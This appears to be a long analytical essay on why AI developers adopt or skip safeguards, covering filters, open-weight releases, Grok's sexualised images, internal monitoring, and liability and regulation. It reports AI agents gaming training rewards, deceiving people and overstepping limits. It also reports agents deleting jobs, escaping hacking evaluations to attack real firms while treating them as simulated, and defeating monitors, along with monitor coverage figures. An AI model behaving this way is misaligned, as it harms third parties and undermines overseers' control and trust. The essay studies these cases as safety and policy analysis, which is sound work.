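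Anthropic gave way within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic has kept it, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

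The filter's existence doesn't show whether its purpose was safety or competition, because a company worried about reckless rivals and a company worried about successful ones would both build it. Anthropic did disclose the limits, though only deep in a long document, and a company set on secretly sabotaging its rivals would be unlikely to do that. But its stated worry was about developers with poor safeguards, and the filter doesn't distinguish them from careful ones. A security company can get fewer blocks by proving that it is trustworthy, while Anthropic's two verification programmes offer no such route to AI researchers, including academics who pose no competitive threat. That makes the commercial explanation more plausible than it would be for the biology filter, though a programme for AI researchers would also be harder to run, since knowledge of how to train a model spreads easily.

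Both motives may have been at work. Which was stronger makes little difference to the developer's decision, but it matters a good deal to the public, because when a safeguard protects the developer's market position, *B* stays large however small the risk becomes. The developer then has no reason of its own to remove the safeguard when it is no longer needed.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these private benefits. It can no longer look for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, and rivals can copy the model by downloading it.

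Companies publish weights anyway because they expect to earn money or gain influence in other ways. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, and in June it released an open model called Nemotron 3 Ultra. A good free model gives more organisations a reason to buy chips. A company whose model is somewhat behind the best may struggle to sell access to it, but can attract many users by giving it away, then sell a hosted version to those who don't want to run it themselves. Outside programmers will also improve the model and build tools for it at no cost to the company.

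Some customers want open weights to avoid the safeguards on hosted models. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers has no data retention policy to negotiate, and a biologist can use an open model without a filter blocking harmless questions. Lambert wrote that the restrictions on Fable 5 had motivated people building open models, who want AI systems they can trust, modify and control. Each restriction a hosted developer adds may therefore send some customers to models with fewer safeguards, which raises the developer's *C* and reduces the protection the public gets from the restriction.

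Developers have to apply most of the remaining safeguards before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, test it, or decide not to publish it. Refusals give weak protection here because anyone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Leaving out dangerous material should work for longer, since a user can't extract knowledge the model never acquired, but a determined user can collect the material and train the model on it.

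Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic and the US agencies accuse of distillation, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. It released the model in October 2026 and the weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

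Moonshot gave up only 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would have gained over the old one, about a sixth, so the public still received a far better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before. The model's failure rate did double, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter if the tasks it now fails are the most dangerous ones. A likely reason Moonshot gave up so little is that finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, and a company that removed everything useful to hackers would be left with a poor programming model.

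Moonshot still gave something up, because security workers lose those 9.5 points as well as criminals, and Moonshot can't restore them for vetted users without training a separate model. A hosted developer can keep the ability, block it for the public and sell it to approved customers. A company that releases open weights gets only a better reputation with governments and cautious customers in return for the lost usefulness. Commercially, that makes Moonshot's choice more surprising than Anthropic's filters.

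Publishing weights also changes the value of testing a model before release. Suppose a model has an unnoticed ability that lets criminals do $1 million of damage a month, and the developer discovers it after two months. If the model is hosted, a new filter could stop the damage at $2 million. If the weights are open, the damage might continue for two years, until defences improve, and reach $24 million. A test that would have revealed the ability is then worth 12 times as much to society. It may still be worth less to the developer than it would be for a hosted model, because no company holds a record of what people did with the open model, and victims will find it hard to show which model an attacker used.

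Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, was among the weaker models that matched Fable 5 when Anthropic investigated the June bypass. A filter does little to stop attackers from getting help with a task that a downloadable model can do. It is more useful for restricting abilities that only the best hosted models have, and it becomes less useful as open models catch up.

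### Grok and the market for fewer restrictions

A consumer product can compete by allowing more than its rivals do. Elon Musk's company xAI marketed its chatbot Grok partly this way. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" setting for sexual material. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexual depiction of children, but the product did not necessarily enforce them.

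In late December 2025 X, xAI's social network, added a button that let users use Grok to edit any picture posted there, without the consent of the person in it. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes on 2 January 2026, and Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them.

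The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, or some 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudity, and it couldn't tell how many were alterations of real photographs because it didn't have the users' prompts. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, but even half that estimate would mean more than 1,000 such images a day.

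On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies to Grok. Payment makes users easier to identify, which may deter some of them from misusing the feature. The restriction also gave people a reason to subscribe, and the British prime minister's office complained that X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Grok's separate app and website still offered image tools for free.

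Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings later that month, under laws that applied to X or to the images. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

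The new limits worked badly at first. When Reuters reporters tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues in the days after the announcement, it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, in many cases after the reporters had said that the subject did not consent. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests. Other companies therefore had the necessary safeguards, so a lack of technology can't explain why xAI launched without them.

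The business model explains more. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pushed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok, which the company tracked in "user active seconds". It also reported that daily downloads of the app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Some of the increase may have come from news coverage or from people with no interest in such images. But a company that judges its product by how much time people spend on it has little reason to remove a feature that attracts users, and the women in the photographs were mostly not the people choosing whether to use Grok.

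The threat of losing whole countries as markets strengthened the financial case for filtering. Suppose a filter would cost the company $10 million a year in lost subscriptions, and a ban in some country would cost it $50 million. The filter then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points. The same reasoning would lead a company to filter most strictly where a government is ready to act, and X's decision to block some images only where they are illegal is consistent with this.

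## Safeguards on a company's own use of its AI

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Outsiders see almost nothing of it, whereas anyone on X could see what Grok posted, and several governments acted within weeks. No customer asks for safeguards on internal use or leaves because they are missing, and any delay they cause affects the company's own research.

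Developers now rely heavily on their own models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of Anthropic's new production code. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi discusses Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. Because customers will not have access to Model 2, they will not complain about its filters or refuse to buy it without them.

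Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research, and a new model makes that research 20% more productive. The gain is worth $400 million a year, so holding the model back would cost about $15 million for two weeks of tests, or $1.1 million for one day.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting more staff use the model as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. A one-day review can't show what an agent will do over weeks of work on real systems, so a developer that wants to start quickly has to rely more on monitoring.

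Offline monitoring examines records of what AI agents have already done, which takes computing and reviewers' time but doesn't keep researchers waiting. Blocking monitoring checks each action before it happens and can prevent damage, but every mistaken block interrupts someone's work. A developer in a hurry will therefore prefer offline monitoring, although Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview that it is unsuitable for irreversible harm.

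### What the company itself could lose

A developer has strong selfish reasons to watch its own agents, because those agents work close to its most valuable property. The dangers described in Anthropic's April assessment include agents planting weaknesses in the company's code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying themselves to computers outside the company.

Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if an AI agent or a thief got its best model's weights out of the company. A monitor costing $5 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that loss by half a percentage point. The avoided loss is a large private co-benefit *B* in the rule for adopting a safeguard, so the developer has a reason to buy the monitor even if it doesn't care about harm to strangers.

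Accidents are a more common reason to adopt these safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's commentary, describes one at Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered any of the agents, so Anthropic found out from the deletions. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

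Developers also have a commercial reason to stop models from learning to cheat during training, since a model that fakes success is a poor product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two such steps. In February the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing new tasks faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults.

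This self-interest is weaker where the damage is hard to see. A bug in a product loses customers, but a bug that makes a safety test falsely reassuring may speed up a release, and the company may never trace a later disaster to that bug.

### What developers say they monitor

OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using its most powerful model to read each agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. It sends the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in its first five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent pursuing a hidden plan.

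The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported through internal channels, as well as cases they had not reported. Employees mostly notice obvious misbehaviour, so this is limited evidence that the monitor works well. It also checked actions after the agent had taken them, though OpenAI hoped to make the checks fast enough to happen beforehand.

Anthropic had two offline monitors in April. One read only what the model wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also read the prompt. Both covered most internal users, but coverage varied greatly with the kind of work.

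| Internal traffic | Read by the output-only monitor | Read by the monitor that also sees prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent tools | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
| Other work in which the model uses tools | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Not covered | 0.02% |

Anything the output-only monitor flagged also went to the other monitor. Sampling a quarter of exchanges reaches more than a quarter of jobs, because agents' jobs are long. In a job with ten actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one, compared with 2% if it sampled 0.2% of exchanges.

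Automatic filters discarded most of the flags, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts average about 45 a week. These similar figures probably depend more on how much a small team can read than on how often agents misbehave, since each company decides what is serious enough to show to a person.

Filtering a monitor's alerts can hide real damage. Anthropic's monitor flagged two earlier incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted many jobs, but later filters, which focus on catastrophic risks, probably dropped them before anyone saw them. In a small test, Anthropic added five records of bad behaviour to a day's traffic, and the filters forwarded four of them.

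The non-profit METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* compares safeguards at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with what AI agents there could do. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't make it highly robust. It expected that to change substantially within months.

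According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also found that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but this protects a company only if it chooses to investigate.

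METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitors and defeated them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the notes and planning behind the attacks, as they would for most AI agents. METR therefore thinks it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors in the same way.

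### What outsiders can learn

METR does not rank the four companies, and says it tried not to invite striking comparisons between them. Each company could leave the project unannounced until it approved the release of its private information. It could also have private details removed or made anonymous. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected its choices. These terms probably persuaded companies to take part, but a customer who wanted to reward the developer with the best internal monitoring still couldn't tell which one that was.

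*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish more about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally. A developer would report, for example, how long its agents run without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how it has tested its monitors.

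Such disclosures carry risks for the developer. Competitors could learn where it uses AI in research, attackers could learn about its defences, and admitting that agents work with little supervision could attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They also expect some developers to improve their practices to look "best in class" beside a competitor that publishes more.

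Such competition would help only if the disclosures were accurate, and a company may not know the state of its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards on contractors who helped train its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected roughly 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted. As ai.rud.is explains, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But if Anthropic had described these safeguards in good faith in January 2026, its description would have been wrong.

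### The break-ins of July 2026

Anthropic's offline monitoring also did not cover most evaluations, the tests that developers run to learn what a model can do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had escaped from one such test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It stopped its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. On 30 July, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

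In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was in fact open. An outside partner had built the test environment, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
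| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Recognised this, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation, and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

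The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Zvi objects that Anthropic's August risk report relies on monitoring to reveal serious misbehaviour, even though the company missed these attacks until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

Reviewing a random sample would probably have missed the three incidents too. They involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read a random 1% would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

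The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so the company had protected itself better than it had protected third parties. The rule for adopting a safeguard predicts this. Anthropic's more innocent explanation is that a test with only fictional targets can appear to carry little risk. Both explanations could be true, since people tend to look for risks where they could lose something themselves.

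Anthropic's work on security that spring fits the same pattern. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. At $500,000 a year per engineer, three months of the engineers' time would cost about $19 million, not counting the delayed features. Anthropic wanted to protect its models and systems from well-resourced attackers and from its own agents. It says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that outside partners ran.

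After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Offline monitoring now covers most other internal work by agents that use its leading models.

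Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to the following practices. By default, the test environment has no internet connection, and the partner verifies this before each evaluation. The prompt lists the allowed targets and actions. A monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond those limits.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment, after testing how the models reacted to altered versions of the records. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames the models' reckless behaviour and their bias towards treating real systems as simulated, as well as the open connection. It also found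 a fourth incident, from January, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

The July explanation was more comfortable for Anthropic, since closing a connection is easier than retraining a model. But Anthropic published the correction itself and agreed to let METR investigate with access to staff and records. OpenAI had already allowed a similar investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, spent six days at OpenAI.

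Anthropic found that the existing hacking filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three July incidents, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. It had deliberately turned the filters off because a filtered model can't show its full hacking ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that stops a model only when it leaves the test. Such a monitor uses some computing power and occasionally interrupts a run, and Anthropic had one working within about a month of having a reason to build it.

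### A limited budget for safety

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the organization, models how companies make such decisions. In the model, a developer gives up some of an AI system's usefulness in return for safety, up to a limit called its safety budget. People who want more safety can invent measures that reduce usefulness less, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

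Shlegeris describes two situations in which a developer might behave this way. In one, a "rushed reasonable developer" agrees with the safety advocate about the risks but can't go slowly, perhaps because it thinks a rival a year behind would be dangerous if it caught up. It can give up only a limited amount of usefulness, so it chooses the measures that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost. A new monitor that does the same job with less delay helps because it leaves room for another safeguard.

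Making such a developer more capable can therefore make it safer. If extra speed matters less the further ahead a developer is, one with a bigger lead will give up more speed for safety. This conclusion is convenient for any developer. Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread between companies.

Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about these risks than the advocate does, but the advocate has some influence over the developer. Staff are the clearest example of advocates with such influence. Suppose 20 researchers threaten to resign over safety, and each departure would cost the company $500,000 in recruitment and lost work. The company would accept safeguards costing up to $10 million to keep them. If the researchers choose the safeguards and understand the risks, they will pick the ones that remove the most risk for that sum.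 They are also well placed to see whether the company implements the safeguards it agreed to, which outsiders usually can't do.

Staff can also get safeguards improved without threats. METR tested Anthropic's monitors for three weeks because an Anthropic employee proposed it. The test required one researcher's time, a very small part of a safety budget, and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

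Public statements are harder to interpret. In August 2026, many Anthropic employees signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate the pace of AI development. Some of the company's senior leaders also signed it, so it put little pressure on management, and it called for action by the whole industry.

### Satisfying the people who complain

Shlegeris thinks the model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is dangerous, such as regulators, the public, or employees who haven't thought much about the subject. The company then chooses whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little to reduce the risk.

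Suppose one of a company's AI agents carries out a break-in, and the company expects the resulting resignations and bad publicity to cost it $15 million a year. It can check each test's internet connection before the test starts, or it can announce a yearly two-week pause in internal use of its newest model. Suppose also that the pause would calm critics far more, because they can see and understand it.

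| | Connection checks | Announced pause |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2 million | $6 million |
| Cut in the yearly chance of another break-in | 2 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Cost per percentage point | $1 million | $12 million |
| Share of the $15 million it saves by calming critics | 20%, or $3 million | 80%, or $12 million |
| Net gain to the company | $1 million | $6 million |

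A reasonable developer in a rush would start with the checks, which remove risk at a twelfth of the price of the pause. A company that only wants to calm its critics chooses the pause. It won't then add the checks, because they cost $2 million and would save only $600,000, a fifth of the $3 million of trouble that remains.

Shlegeris concludes that safety advocates should consider how easy a measure is to demand, explain and verify, as well as how much it reduces the AI's usefulness. He also favours techniques that still work when a company adopts them without much conviction. This is one reason he has been enthusiastic about AI control, the study of safeguards that work even if the model is untrustworthy, because outsiders can test these safeguards more easily than a model's intentions.

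Critics can tell when the company stops using visible measures, an advantage the table leaves out. Nobody noticed for eleven months that the filters on Anthropic's contractors were off. If the connection checks lapsed unnoticed for nine months of the year, they would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the same as the pause, though in this example they would still cost a third as much.

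After the July incidents, Anthropic paused tests and training, which sent a clear public message. It also required partners to verify their network settings, which few people outside the field would have thought to demand. So public pressure doesn't always lead a company to neglect less visible safeguards, particularly when it has just learned exactly what went wrong.

The company may also adopt the duller safeguard if a break-in would damage its own systems. In the example, if another break-in would do $100 million of damage to those systems, the connection checks would save the company an average of $2 million a year on top of the $600,000, so it would adopt both the checks and the pause. It would adopt only the pause if all the damage would fall on outsiders who could not make it pay.

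## How liability, regulation and insurance change the decision

The company in that example adopted the measure its critics could see and skipped the one that would have removed more risk. A government can push a developer toward the same choice if it punishes failures that are easy to demonstrate. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 may have had this effect.

### What developers learned from the Fable 5 suspension

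On 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States, some of them Anthropic's own staff. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter that blocked harmless requests more often.

The order followed a report that somebody had bypassed the model's security filter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a grave weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive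 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models.

If a developer sells $50 million a week, the invented figure used earlier, a 19-day suspension costs it about $136 million in sales. A stricter filter that drives away 1% of sales costs $26 million a year, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a suspension by about 19 percentage points. The avoided suspension is part of *B* in the rule for adopting a safeguard, and the developer gains it whether or not the filter ever stops an attack.

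The new filter fits this reasoning fairly well. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, attackers could find them with another model, so the filter does little to stop them. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. On this account, the new filter mostly serves to reassure the government, and it inconveniences programmers whose harmless requests trigger it.

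In *Fable is Back*, Alberto expects developers to keep erring towards strictness because the government can shut a company down, while users can only get annoyed. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, which supports this prediction. But in August, six weeks after the suspension ended, Anthropic greatly narrowed its biology filter, so the scare did not make it stricter about everything. The order was not about biology, however, and a developer may well be slower to relax a filter that officials have already complained about.

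Punishing a developer when somebody finds a bypass also gives it a reason to stop people from looking. The report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. A more timid company might invite fewer outside testers or forbid them to share what they find. Anthropic instead opened a programme for researchers to submit bypasses and promised to tell the government about significant ones.

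It also proposed that the industry score each bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A developer could then disclose a minor bypass with less fear of losing its product. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first measure.

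The legal basis for the order was uncertain. The Commerce Department imposed it through a letter telling one company that it needed a licence, without public rulemaking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export, since the user never receives the model itself and the department had previously treated cloud computing as outside its rules. A customer made a similar argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Such doubts would have been little help to a developer losing sales every day, because a court case takes far longer than 19 days.

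It was also unclear why the order covered only Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, and that some people suspected the government of singling it out. Other developers couldn't tell whether a better filter or better relations with the administration would have prevented the suspension. If they concluded that better relations would have prevented it, they would spend money on lobbying instead of filters.

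The government lifted the controls in exchange for promises. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company also offered the government early access to some future models, computing power, and staff to work alongside its testers. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process for switching models off. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that two congressmen introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face incident.

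More predictable instruments change different terms of the decision rule. Liability raises *a*, the developer's share of the harm. A legal requirement in effect adds the expected penalty for skipping a safeguard to *B*. Insurance turns a possible future loss into a premium the developer pays now. A requirement that binds every competitor lowers *C*, because customers who dislike a safeguard can no longer avoid it by switching to another developer.

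### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

The best-known lawsuits concern young people who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. These cases are fairly favourable for liability because the victim is identifiable, the family can sue, and the stored conversation shows what the model wrote. As a result, *a* can be much larger than for a hacking attack whose victim never learns which model the attacker used.

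| Lawsuit | Safeguards that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son | December 2024: Character.AI announces a more restricted model for under-18s. November 2025: it ends open-ended chats for them |
| August 2025: the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sue OpenAI | September 2025: OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| November 2025: seven more suits accuse OpenAI of causing deaths or psychological harm | January 2026: OpenAI begins estimating users' ages so that it can apply extra protection to minors |

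In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling made developers more likely to have to pay in such cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

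The safeguards came soon after the lawsuits, but the companies were under other pressure too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots, and parents testified in the Senate. In October California passed a law regulating them. The lawsuits also brought enormous publicity, which can cost a company more than the damages. Liability seems to have contributed, and the companies could evidently have built these safeguards earlier. In the case of Grok's sexualised images, by contrast, governments acted within days, before any court had ruled.

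The Raine case also shows how liability could discourage monitoring. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. Such a record helps a plaintiff prove that the company could have known he was at risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer either to act on its flags or to stop flagging messages. Courts can prevent developers from choosing to stop by treating a failure to monitor as negligence in itself, at least where other developers routinely monitor.

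### Damages too large to pay

As described earlier, liability for a large disaster is limited because the developer can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares the possible damage with Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

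Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't. The proposal is based on state funds that use money from other insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose five developers can each pay up to $50 billion, and one of them causes $100 billion of damage. Under ordinary liability, the victims are compensated for only half of it. Under Friedman's plan, the other four developers cover the missing $50 billion, perhaps in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If such a disaster has a 0.1% chance each year, the developer with the largest share expects to lose $20 million a year through a rival's carelessness. It would spend up to that amount each year to prevent the disaster, for instance by giving the rival a good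 filter for free or by agreeing on outside audits. Friedman suggests that Congress exempt such agreements from competition law.

The developer that causes the disaster still loses $50 billion, so it has no more reason of its own to be careful than before, and the plan depends on pressure from its competitors. Developers would need to know a lot about each other's safeguards, most of which are hidden inside the companies. The suggested formula is also a problem because computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is and are weak evidence of how careful it is. A developer that installed a better filter would owe the same amount unless somebody measured the filter and included it in the formula.

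One objection is that companies will take more risks if competitors share the bill. Friedman replies that competitors need pay nothing until the responsible company has exhausted its own money. He adds that judgment-proof companies, which can't pay all the damages they owe, already leave part of the bill to the public, whereas competitors can at least do something about the risk. He would consider sparing a company from bankruptcy if its collapse might make everyone less safe, for example because less scrupulous developers would buy its technology. The company might then receive the competitors' money as a loan.

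All of this matters less if developers can pay the damages they owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof. It attributes weak safety instead to the large initial cost of safety research that rivals can copy, the race for market share, overconfidence among founders, and each company's tendency to ignore the damage its accident would do to the whole industry's reputation.

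Whether Friedman or Trout is right depends on the size of the disaster. A company worth $2 trillion could cover the cost of Katrina 16 times over but only an eighth of the cost of the pandemic, and its shares would presumably be worth much less after it caused such a disaster. Some developers are also worth far less than $2 trillion.

Even where Trout is right, the developer's share can stay low. In the earlier example where several limits together reduced *a* to 10%, the developer could pay only half of what it owed. If it could pay everything, *a* would rise only to 20%. The safeguard in the main example would then be worth $10 million a year to the developer, still half of its cost. Making it easier to establish who caused a harm would therefore raise *a* at least as much as finding more money to pay claims. Friedman concedes part of this point, acknowledging that shared liability has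 no effect if courts rarely hold the first company liable.

### What the laws and the accord require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed laws for the most capable models. The White House has relied on voluntary promises.

| Instrument | What it requires on safeguards | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, assess risks from internal use, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
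| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same after amendments, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories assess severe risks, apply safeguards until they judge those risks acceptable, protect the model from theft and report to the EU's AI Office | None under the code itself; the AI Act behind it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Published in July 2025; the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
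| White House accord | Signatories monitor safety internally, set technical controls, hire auditors and have the board review compliance | None | Signed on 29 September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December |

A developer can comply with the AI Act without signing the EU's code, but must then show its compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

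None of the four instruments requires a developer to run a particular filter. California mainly requires companies to write down what they will do and then do it. This approach suits a field where methods change every few months. A detailed rule written in early 2025, for example, might have required the filter that used 23.7% more computing. But a company can reduce its legal risk under this approach by promising less.

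The fines also differ greatly. In the main example, the developer needs another $15 million a year in expected benefit before the $20 million safeguard is worth adopting. A single $1 million fine would not change its decision. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, so a 2.5% yearly chance of that fine would be enough to justify the safeguard. A low fine may still matter to a company that sells to banks and governments, which may not want a supplier that has broken a safety law.

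California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Confidentiality presumably makes companies more candid with the state, but it also leaves victims about as likely to discover who harmed them as they would be without the reports. If the reports helped victims do this, they could encourage safeguards more than the fines do.

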